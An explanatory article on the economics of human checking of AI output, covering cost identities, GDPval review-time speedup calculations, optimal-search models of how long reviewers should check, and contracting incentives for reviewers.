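# The cost of human checking of AI systems: how it is modelled, measured and priced

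## What it means to count checking as a cost

An AI system can draft a tax memo, write code or read a breast scan, but someone usually has to be paid to check the result before anyone relies on it. Economists, firms and regulators have started to treat this checking as an input with a price. They ask how the price changes as AI systems produce more, make fewer errors, take on longer tasks and move to new versions. The idea predates AI, as the quality engineer Armand Feigenbaum proposed in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1956 that factories add up all they spend on preventing faults, inspecting for them, fixing the ones that inspectors find and paying for the ones that customers find. Calculations of the cost of AI-assisted work include inspection, repair and customers' losses in almost the same form.

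An accounting firm might use an AI system to draft memos for clients. Verification means checking whether a particular output is good enough to use, as when a tax adviser compares the figures in one memo with the client's records. Oversight is the wider human work of watching the system, stepping in and answering for results. It includes the work of the partner who decides which memos the system may draft and responds when one goes wrong. Review time is the minutes a person spends checking one output. It includes the half hour the adviser spends on the memo but not an hour spent rewriting a bad one. Verification cost is review time multiplied by the reviewer's wage, plus tools and overheads. The error rate is the share of outputs with a fault that matters. An escaped error is a fault that checking missed and that reaches the user, such as a wrong deduction that the client then files.

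The firm bears a fixed cost once, however many memos it produces, such as a week of testing before it adopts the system. It bears a marginal cost for each further memo, such as the adviser's half hour. One person's fixed cost can sometimes lower many other people's marginal costs. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes this for scientific papers, where the author lays out an argument clearly once, which reduces the work each later reader must do to verify it.

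### Adding up the cost of one output

The simplest cost identity has four terms:

cost of a usable output = generation + review + (error rate × repair) + (escaped errors × damage each does)

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) adds up the minutes spent specifying the task, waiting for the draft, checking it and repairing the faults found, plus the minutes that somebody later loses to the faults that the reviewer missed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a similar sum for a worker who hands a task to an AI. It adds the AI's running cost, the cost of verifying and the cost of redoing the task after a detected error, and counts the loss from failure separately.

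Some round numbers show how the terms compare. Anthropic's list price for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest public models, is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word on average). If the firm feeds in 10,000 tokens of client papers and gets back a 3,000-token memo, generation costs 20 cents. The remaining figures are invented. The adviser costs the firm $60 an hour and spends half an hour checking each memo. One memo in ten has a fault, and the adviser catches nine faults in ten. A repair takes an hour, and each fault the adviser misses does $500 of damage.

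| Term | Adviser checks every memo | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Review | $30.00 | $0 |
| Repair of caught faults | 9% × $60 = $5.40 | $0 |
| Damage from escaped errors | 1% × $500 = $5.00 | 10% × $500 = $50.00 |
| Average cost per memo | $40.60 | $50.20 |

Review makes up about three-quarters of the total cost. Halving the time the adviser spends checking would save the firm $15 a memo, while halving Anthropic's prices would save 10 cents. But if each escaped error did $10,000 of damage, the expected cost of escaped errors would rise to $100 and become by far the largest cost, even though the adviser checks everything.

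The damage figure is also the one nobody can look up. Lijo calculates the cost of an escaped error at which a decision changes, rather than assuming a cost. In the memo example, checking every memo pays once an escaped error costs more than about $393. The threshold can also be expressed as an error rate. Baudin (2017), writing on factory inspection, describes a rule that the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. The rule divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defects is above the result, the factory should inspect every piece, and if it is below, none. For the memos, that gives $30 / $500, or 6%. Deming's ratio leaves out repair and missed faults, and including them raises the threshold to about 7.6%, still below the assumed error rate of 10%.

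The terms aren't independent, which makes the identity easy to misuse. A firm can eliminate its review costs by not reviewing. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to deal with them. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues as the people who tend to bear the consequences when AI users check too little.

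Huang and colleagues assume that each extra unit of checking effort catches fewer additional errors and costs more than the last, since a reviewer first spots the obvious faults and then has to recompute results or consult a specialist. The assumption is plausible, and if it holds, catching nearly all the errors may cost far more than the first half hour of checking.

### Four senses of "scale"

People who ask whether checking can scale may have any of four things in mind.

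People who count checking as a cost may mean that it grows with the volume of output. If an adviser reads every memo the AI writes, this growth is linear. Sixteen half-hour reviews fill an eight-hour day, and the seventeenth memo waits or needs another adviser. The firm can slow the growth by having a person review only some memos, selected by risk, by the AI's own confidence or at random, but it then accepts whatever errors escape among the rest. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery with AI, includes a similar limit in research. When checking a candidate result costs much more than generating it, the pace of discovery depends on the capacity to check, and cheaper generation hardly helps.

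Changing the error rate has a different effect. If the next model gets one memo in a hundred wrong instead of one in ten, the average costs of repair and damage both fall tenfold, to 54 and 50 cents, but the adviser still needs half an hour to confirm that a sound memo is sound. The average total cost therefore falls only from $40.60 to $31.24. A sensible adviser might respond by checking less. In Lijo's baseline model, a reviewer who weighs checking time against risk cuts that time by the same number of minutes for every tenfold fall in the error rate, until checking is no longer worthwhile.

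Checking effort can also depend on the length or difficulty of the task. The cost formula in *NOVA* allows effort to grow faster than the length of the output. For instance, if effort grew with length to the power 1.5, doubling the length would multiply the effort by about 2.8. *NOVA* does not measure the actual rate of growth. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, doubt that length is the right measure in research. A short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly approve a long synthesis of familiar material. They think checking time depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, what the reviewer already knows and what follows if the contribution is wrong.

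Finally, the amount of checking can grow with the number of updates and sites. Revalidation means checking a system again after it, its data or its surroundings have changed. A hospital network that updates a scan-reading system four times a year, and tests each version separately at 50 hospitals, runs 200 rounds of revalidation a year. That number is the same whether the system reads ten thousand scans or ten million, so a busy network can spread the cost over many more scans than a small clinic can.

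Each of these can follow its own curve, and all of them can apply to a single organisation at once. The accounting firm's checking cost per memo might fall because the AI makes fewer errors, while its total bill rises because it now produces five times as many memos and the system changes every other month. Whether checking gets cheaper as AI improves therefore depends on which quantity is growing.

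### Why the question became pressing

AI output has become cheap and fast to generate, but people read no faster than before. Anthropic charges a fifth less for its current model than for that model's immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, put the cost of running several strong models at between $0.55 and $1.23 per task on its main index. Its page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists an output speed of 62.2 tokens a second, or roughly 2,800 words a minute, and a firm can run many copies at once.

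By comparison, *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. One copy of the model therefore writes about twelve times as fast as the average adult reads. There is no sign that people are reading faster than they used to. On one speed test that Brysbaert cites, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Reading time is also only the minimum that checking takes. After spending nine and a half minutes reading a 2,250-word memo, an adviser still has to check it against the client's records.

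Mathematics offers a recent example of AI output arriving faster than people can check it. Celik and Al-Hashimi write that mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts a month later. Software can confirm that a formal proof follows from its starting statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement captures the problem they meant.

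Generation can be a significant expense. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office tasks, The Decoder reported costs per task of $10.41 to $17.79 for Claude Opus 5, depending on the effort level the user selects, and $22.30 for Fable 5. But these are also the jobs whose results take a person longest to check, so they lack an advantage that the first popular AI products had. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), who argue that human capacity to verify will limit growth, observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that those products clustered where a user could judge the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code.

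### Whether machines will make checking cheap too

The opposing view is that checking will get cheaper as generation does, because a model that can write a memo can also read one, at machine speed and priced by the token. Some evidence supports this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which ran automated reviewers over astrophysics papers containing planted errors, recorded charges of $0.34 to $2.41 per paper for the systems that bill by use. Lijo ran 540 sessions in which an AI reviewer or drafter worked on short financial briefs, at a total cost of $9.27 at list prices. Machine checking can still cost far more than machine writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that two inexpensive models produced a misleading news article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent needed over 20 cents to fact-check it. But 20 cents is still very little for a firm that now pays an adviser $30.

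The errors that AI reviewers miss matter more than the price of using them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 planted errors, in which the best single model caught 71 and the worst system caught 30. Catalini and colleagues call AI checking of AI a "tempting shortcut", because systems with the same blind spots will pass each other's mistakes. The test is partly evidence against this concern, since the systems together caught 93 errors and so did not all miss the same ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* likewise found only a weak correlation, 0.27, between two of its best systems. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though, and an automated reviewer, like a person, can check too little. When Lijo told a reviewer model that the drafts were wrong 3% of the time, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let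 a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through.

By the cost identity, the accounting firm would cut its average cost per memo from $40.60 to $21.40 if it replaced the adviser's check with a $2 machine check that caught seven faults in ten and raised no false alarms. The machine check is cheaper overall unless an escaped error does more than about $1,460 of damage. So the optimists are probably already right about a great deal of low-stakes work, and they would be right about much more if the machine caught 95 faults in 100.

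### Measured, reported and estimated costs

Three kinds of evidence bear on the cost of checking. The first is time measured with a stopwatch or software log, as in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks on which expert review took 109 minutes. Measured time shows how long particular people took under particular conditions. Finding the errors they missed requires an audit of the finished work, which Lijo recommends doing blind. The result can also depend on how the times are combined. Lijo re-analysed 246 programming tasks timed by the nonprofit evaluator METR and found that AI slowed the work by 19% or 24%, depending on whether one averages proportional changes or adds up total hours.

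Reported time comes from asking people. Surveys reach far more workplaces than experiments do, and they can show how common a habit is and how it differs between groups. They are less reliable for measuring minutes, since people can misjudge their own time. METR's developers, for example, misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said that they check AI output at least some of the time. This suggests that checking is widespread, or at least that people think they ought to claim it, but it doesn't show how long they spend, because the answer covers both a glance and an afternoon's work.

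Regulators usually estimate compliance costs before a rule takes effect, by multiplying the hours they expect firms to spend by an assumed wage. These estimates show what officials expect compliance to involve and which assumption affects the total most. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a research simulation of AI-assisted review in the US food-aid programme, also relies on assumptions. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable payment errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. As the assumed AI detection rate rises from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target for payment errors rises from 17 to 21 with AI-flagged review alone, and from 25 to 27 when ordinary review continues alongside it. The result is fairly steady across that range, but only measurement could show how often real caseworkers correct flagged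 errors.

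## GDPval: when an expert reviews every AI draft

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in the autumn of 2025, is a rare source of measured review times for work that takes most of a day, because OpenAI timed the experts who judged the models' output. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) put leading models at "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, but noted that these figures leave out human oversight. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, added the time an expert would need to review each draft and redo the rejected ones. This reduced GPT-5's speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times.

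### What OpenAI measured

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, which gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made in response. In one example, from the conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated procedure for handling reservations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the timings come from 220 that OpenAI published.

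An expert in the same occupation scores a model by reading the request and the files, ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justifying the ranking in writing. The blinding is imperfect because Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who graded the same work agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The estimate of time saved needs four quantities:

- H is the time a professional takes to do the task alone, 404 minutes on average. The task writers reported these times and other experts in the occupation corrected them. At median US wages, 404 minutes of this work costs $361.
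- R is the review time, 109 minutes on average, or $86. It comes from software that logged how long graders took, counting only the first time each grader saw a task.
- M is the time the model takes to produce a draft, averaged over three runs. For GPT-5 it works out at about 4.5 minutes, at a cost of 76 cents.
- w is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's product to the professional's. GPT-5's was 39.0%.

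H is the least certain of these because it is self-reported. The paper also gives two different averages for it. A summary of the same 220 tasks lists a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) and a median of five hours.

### One reviewed try

Suppose a professional gives each task to the model, waits for the draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough, the professional uses it. If not, the professional throws it away and does the whole task by hand. The wait and the review happen every time, while the redo happens only when the professional rejects the draft, which has probability 1 − w. The expected time is therefore

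E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, that gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives the speedup of 1.12. The same calculation in dollars gives $307, compared with $361, so the cost falls by a factor of 1.18.

A professional who tries the model first spends M + R minutes on every task and avoids H minutes of work on a fraction w of them. This saves time on average only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. At GPT-5's speed, that threshold is 113.5/404, or about 28%, and GPT-5's w is 11 percentage points above it.

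GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced a draft in about 75 seconds. That was 327 times faster than a professional and the fastest of the four models compared, but its drafts won only 12.5% of the time. Averaged across all tasks, accepted drafts saved 50 minutes and reviewing every draft took 109 minutes. The expected total is 464 minutes per task, an hour more than the professional would take working alone, which gives a speedup of 0.87.

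This calculation overstates the time saved because it multiplies the average win rate by the average task length. Models won most often on tasks that take people under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, so an accepted draft tends to save less than the average 404 minutes. GPT-5's gain would disappear if the tasks on which its drafts won took a professional less than 291 minutes on average.

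### Trying again instead of redoing the work

A professional who rejects a draft could also ask for another. The second review happens only if the first draft fails, which has probability 1 − w, the third only if the first two fail, which has probability (1 − w)², and so on. If all n drafts fail, the professional does the task by hand. Adding up the series gives

E[Tₙ] = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

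As n grows, the chance of a redo shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches (M + R)/w, where 1/w is the average number of drafts needed to get an acceptable one. GPT-5 needs about 2.6 drafts, which take 291 minutes to produce and review, so the speedup is 1.39. GPT-4o needs eight, so its user would spend nearly 15 hours per task, almost all of it reviewing drafts, and the speedup falls to 0.46.

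The formula gives every new draft the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. This favours the model, because a task it has already failed twice is probably one it does badly. Patwardhan and colleagues describe an opposite bias in a footnote, where they write that they are "over-penalizing the model" because a professional would adjust the prompt after each failure and would review faster once familiar with the task. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either on these tasks, so 1.39 could be too high or too low.

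### The ceiling that review time sets

If the model were perfect and instant, w would be 1 and M would be 0. Only the review time R would remain, and the speedup would be 404/109, or about 3.7. No improvement to the model can raise that limit while the professional still spends 109 minutes on every draft. Lijo, who derives the limit, compares it to Amdahl's law in computing, by which the part of a job that a machine can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. With GPT-5's actual drafting time, the limit is 3.56. In money, ignoring the price of the draft, it is $361/$86, or 4.2.

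The ceiling applies to people who can't tell in advance which drafts are sound, or who have to check them anyway. A professional who knew that the model was perfect wouldn't review its drafts. The ceiling rises if review gets faster or if someone skips part of it. If review took 55 minutes, the ceiling would be about 7.4.

The speedup also depends on H. With the paper's other average, 569 minutes, the ceiling would be 5.2 and GPT-5's single-try figure would be 1.23. But H may be too high. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for experts working without AI on the same 220 tasks, less than half of OpenAI's median. If the true average were 202 minutes and review still took 109 minutes, the ceiling would be under 1.9, and an expert who tried GPT-5 first would lose time, with a speedup of 0.85.

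### The same sum with newer models

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists GDPval scores for several newer ones. The table below shows the results of the single-try formula for four of them. These results are illustrative, because they use the 2025 values of H and R and depend on the assumption that the new models draft at GPT-5's speed.

| Model | Score used as the acceptance rate | Expected minutes per task | Speedup | Review as a share of the total |
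|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% (w) | 464 | 0.87 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% (w) | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% (wins or ties) | 246 | 1.64 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% (wins or ties) | 193 | 2.09 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% (wins or ties) | 182 | 2.22 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% (wins or ties) | 174 | 2.32 | 62% |

The first two rows use w, which Patwardhan and colleagues define as the share of drafts that graders rated better than the professional's, so a tie counts as a rejection. The other four rows use wins plus ties, which counts a tie as an acceptance. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, treats the two as separate metrics. Counting ties is arguably the better rule for this purpose, since most people would accept a draft as good as their own, but the difference makes the newer models look better by comparison. It is unclear by how much. The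 news site CoinGeek reported at the launch that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of its comparisons, which is close to the 39.0% that the paper calls a win rate, so OpenAI may have included ties in that figure too.

In either case, as the acceptance rate rises, review takes up more of the total and redoing rejected work takes up less. For GPT-5.5, review is already more than three-fifths of the expected time. Raising its score from 84.9% to 100% would increase the speedup from 2.32 to 3.56. Halving review time instead, at the current score, would increase the speedup to about 3.4.

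### How much the assumptions matter

A benchmark grader reads at least two products and writes a justification, whereas a manager reads one draft and may already know the client and the files. These differences suggest that 109 minutes is too long an estimate for review at work. But a grader can spot omissions more easily by comparing the draft with a second answer, and only has to decide which is better. An accountant who signs a tax return has to look for every error that matters and is responsible for any that remain, which suggests that 109 minutes is too short. Which effect is larger probably varies by occupation.

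The assumption that a rejected draft needs a full redo makes a bigger difference. People often fix a bad paragraph or formula and keep the rest. Lijo lets the work of fixing a draft range from nothing to a full redo, which turns GPT-5's speedup of 1.12 into a range from 1.12 to 3.56. OpenAI's follow-up suggests that the true speedup is well inside that range. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", in another 23% the expert judged GPT-5's draft to be better, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the redo rate would fall from 61% to about 18% and GPT-5's speedup would rise to about 2.2. With the same model, a less demanding reviewer would therefore raise the speedup by almost as much as moving to GPT-5.5 appears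 to.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that human work gets reviewed too, but their 404 minutes include only whatever checking the professionals counted when they reported their times. Suppose a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing each task a person completed, including the redone ones. Working without AI would then take 513 minutes and the GPT-5 route 426, for a speedup of 1.20. The maximum speedup would rise to 4.7. Leaving out this review therefore understates the speedup from using a model, though only slightly for GPT-5.

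The formula also assumes every review is correct, so it gives a better result for a hurried reviewer, like the second analyst in Lijo's example. Halving R raises GPT-5's figure from 1.12 to 1.32, no matter how many errors the reviewer misses by rushing. Graders agree only 71% of the time, so some wrong acceptances seem certain, but GDPval doesn't audit accepted work to count them. The formula doesn't address how long a reviewer should look, given the chance of finding an error.

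GDPval also does not put a price on catastrophic errors. The experts who rated GPT-5's losing drafts called about 3% of them catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its drafts. This category includes wrong diagnoses, recommendations to commit fraud and advice that would cause physical harm. A professional would presumably spot most of these. But trying GPT-5 once saves an average of $54 a task, so a single missed error that cost $54,000 would cancel the savings from a thousand tasks.

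Finally, the calculation leaves out the time needed to explain the task. GDPval's requests are complete, and graders rated 89% of those in the public set as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing context, GPT-5 did worse. At work, somebody has to supply that context. If writing it down added 30 minutes, a professional using even a perfect, instant model would be only 2.9 times faster than one working alone.

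### Whether anyone has timed the reviews again

The 109-minute review time comes from experts reviewing the work of 2025 models, and nobody appears to have published a newer figure. OpenAI's page on GPT-5.5 gives a score but no review time. The *GDPval* poster, from a 2026 conference, raises the top score to roughly 74% wins plus ties but also gives no new review time. Review may have become quicker, since half of GPT-5's PDFs once contained stray black squares and newer drafts are presumably cleaner, or slower, if the remaining errors are harder to find.

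Artificial Analysis tests the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval-AA v2, its own adaptation of the tasks. It reports the results in Elo points, which rank models against one another. These scores can't be used as the acceptance rate in the formula, and they don't measure how long an expert needs to check a draft.

Zeinali and colleagues come closest to a new measurement, using records of experts who did the 220 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The recorded time includes writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average than experts without it, a speedup of 1.3. The 95% interval runs from 5% more time to 46% less, and different people worked in the two conditions, so the result is compatible with no gain. Still, it is the only figure here from people using 2026 models on these tasks, and it falls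 within OpenAI's original range of 1.12 to 1.39, well below the 2.1 or more that the formula gives for Opus 4.7.

The study doesn't report review time separately. Its records divide each session into turns and distinguish the expert's active time from waiting, so someone could perhaps extract an estimate from them. The study's quality scores give a rough idea of how good the AI systems' output is. They come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model that judged the output against the experts' work and reached the same verdict as human experts in 23 of 32 test cases. Finding out how many minutes an expert would need to reach that verdict still requires timing experts as they review.

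## What happens to the cost of checking when the AI errs less often

GDPval's formula counts 109 minutes for every review, whether the model gets six drafts in ten wrong or one in a thousand. A reviewer who knew that the model rarely erred would presumably spend less time checking. Lijo calculates how much less, and in that model checking gets cheaper as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, find that a firm must pay more to keep a reviewer alert as errors get rarer, which seems to contradict Lijo. Both results can hold because the reviewer bears the cost of a missed error only in Lijo's model.

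### How long it pays to look

Lijo treats checking as a search for a fault that may not be there. The mathematics comes from B. O. Koopman's wartime work for the US Navy on how to search for targets. A person who looks steadily, with no idea where the target is, has the same chance of finding it in each further minute until it turns up. The model needs five quantities:

- q is the error rate.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
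- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a fault the reviewer finds.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs somebody later.

If there is a fault, a reviewer has a 1 − e^(−V/κ) chance of finding it within V minutes. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

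Catching an error saves c − R minutes, which is the later damage minus the repair. At the start of a review, each minute of looking therefore saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. The saving shrinks as the search goes on, because the reviewer has probably found any fault there was. It makes sense to stop when one more minute of looking saves only one minute, and that happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

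The threshold q† is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (an escaped error takes ten hours to undo), so q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 100 drafts | Expected total, with repair and damage |
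|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85 | 22.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85 | 18.3 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85 | 14.4 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85 | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 3.0 min |

The number of errors that reach the user (fourth column) stays the same as the model's error rate falls from 20% to 1%. As the model improves, the reviewer has less reason to look and shortens the search, so a larger share of the remaining errors gets through, exactly offsetting the drop in errors. A better model therefore makes the work faster, but fewer errors reach the user only once the error rate falls below q† and the reviewer stops checking.

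If clearer sources or better tools instead made faults easier to find, halving κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42% and half as many errors would escape. The best checking time at a 10% error rate would drop from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At a 1% error rate it would rise from under a minute to about two minutes, because a search that was hardly worth starting would become worthwhile. GDPval's ceiling on speedup, which assumes a fixed review time, would also rise as either κ or the error rate fell.

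These results may not hold outside the model. When Lijo replaced Koopman's detection curve with others, checking time no longer followed the logarithm and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. If the reviewer stops at the first fault, 0.60% of drafts pass review with an error when the AI's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more faulty drafts get through when the AI errs less often.

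When Lijo's AI reviewers knew the true error rate, they checked more figures on average as the rate rose, as predicted, but 96% of reviews checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews checked none. At 10% and above, every review checked all the figures, and no errors escaped. Unlike Koopman's ocean, a brief with nine figures can be searched completely, so a thorough reviewer can reduce escaped errors to zero.

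### What over-trust costs, and what it takes to stop

The reviewer in the table knows the error rate. Suppose instead that 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer thinks only 1% are. The reviewer then checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Including the time saved on repairs, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra escaped errors add 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

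Lijo's general formula gives a loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) for a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still checks a little. Overestimating the rate tenfold leads to only seven minutes of unnecessary checking. Too much suspicion is therefore much less wasteful than too little, at least when escaped errors do this much damage.

To stop checking altogether, a firm needs evidence that the error rate is below q†, which it gets by auditing drafts and finding no errors. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of k clean drafts in a row would be (1 − 0.0085)^k. That chance falls below 5% at about k = 350, so a firm that wants 95% confidence needs about that many consecutive audits without a fault, all on the same kind of task. In Lijo's own test, the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no natural errors in 140 briefs, which showed only that its error rate was below 2.1%.

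The audits would have to be more careful than ordinary checks, because a faulty draft would count as clean if the auditor missed the fault. At half an hour each, the 352 audits would take 176 hours. A model that errs in 0.5% of drafts is accurate enough to go unchecked in this example, but it would have only about a 17% chance of passing all 352 audits.

### Why an employee's attention gets more expensive

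Lijo's reviewer minimises total minutes, including those that other people lose later, but an employee on a flat wage has no such reason to check the AI's work. Bastani and Cachon address this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In their model, the firm can't observe how much effort the reviewer chooses to put in, so it has to tie pay to results. Yin, Su and Li, summarising the main result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), write that the pay needed to sustain effort is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, because a reviewer who submits the AI's work unchecked will nearly always be right.

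A simplified derivation, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own, shows where this comes from. Suppose that checking one output costs the reviewer effort worth e, that the output contains an error with probability q, and that a reviewer who checks will catch an error with probability d. The firm pays a bonus b for each error caught. Checking earns the reviewer q × d × b on average, so the reviewer will bother only if

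b ≥ e/(q·d)

With e = $1 and d = 0.8, the bonus has to be at least $25 when 5% of outputs are wrong, and at least $250 when 0.5% are.

The firm's spending depends on whether it pays for caught errors or for right results. A bonus of $250 for each caught error is paid on only 0.4% of outputs, so it averages $1 per output. That average equals the cost of the reviewer's effort and doesn't rise as the AI improves. Often, though, the firm can see only whether the finished work turned out right. When 0.5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, checking raises the chance of a right result from 99.5% to 99.9%. To cover the reviewer's $1 of effort, the reward for a right result must also be $250, but the firm now pays it on nearly every output.

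Yin and colleagues prove that this happens with any pay that rises in a straight line with the number of right results. Their proof also covers random spot checks, because an idle reviewer passes most of them. They also prove that under any pay rule based on accuracy, a risk-neutral reviewer must be paid at least an amount that grows with the logarithm of 1/q. Going from 5% errors to 0.5% multiplies this minimum by about 1.8, compared with ten for straight-line pay, although actual pay could rise faster.

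The paradox is most severe for a firm that can't tell a caught error from a draft that was right to begin with. A firm that keeps both the AI's draft and the reviewer's corrected version can tell them apart, and could pay reviewers a bonus for each error they catch. But a reviewer would earn that bonus on one output in 250 and would have a reason to report errors that don't exist, so somebody would have to confirm each claimed catch.

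Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, lists three things firms may rationally do instead of paying more for review: delay adopting the better AI, drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The idea is older than the current models. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on how giving an AI too much authority can weaken people's motivation.

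### Whose loss it is

The two models share most of their algebra. In Lijo's, checking is worthwhile only if the net damage from an escaped error, c − R, is greater than κ/q. In the bonus formula, the reviewer's reward has to be at least e/(q·d). Both thresholds rise tenfold when the error rate, q, falls tenfold. In Lijo's model, the damage is given and the reviewer cares about all of it, whereas an employee cares about the bonus, which the firm has to set and pay.

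In the earlier example, a check costs $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If an escaped error costs the firm $1,000, the firm wants every output checked as long as more than 0.125% of them are wrong. A reviewer who gets $50 for a catch stops checking once the error rate falls below 2.5%. Both want the check at an error rate of 5%, and neither wants it below 0.125%. At 1%, each check is worth $8 to the firm but only 40 cents to the reviewer, so the reviewer skips a check that the firm would profit from. The contracting problem exists between 0.125% and 2.5%, a range that widens as errors become more expensive for the firm relative to the bonus.

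Lijo's formula can also measure the loss from the mismatch. The best checking time depends on the error rate q multiplied by the net damage c − R, so a reviewer who bears a tenth of the net damage checks for as long as one who bears all of it but underestimates the error rate tenfold. In Lijo's example, either case causes a loss of 33.5 minutes a draft. An employee may both bear only part of the damage and underestimate the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends Bastani and Cachon's model by letting workers misjudge how capable the AI is, and studies how that affects whether a better AI produces better joint work.

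Both models leave out motives for careful work other than pay, such as pride or fear of losing a licence. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Experiments could test this claim.

### What recruiters did with a better algorithm

The best-known experiment on the subject, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, used a prediction algorithm, not a language model. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

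Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from an algorithm and knew whether it was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They practised on the first twelve applications and received feedback. Dell'Acqua based the main results on the other 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

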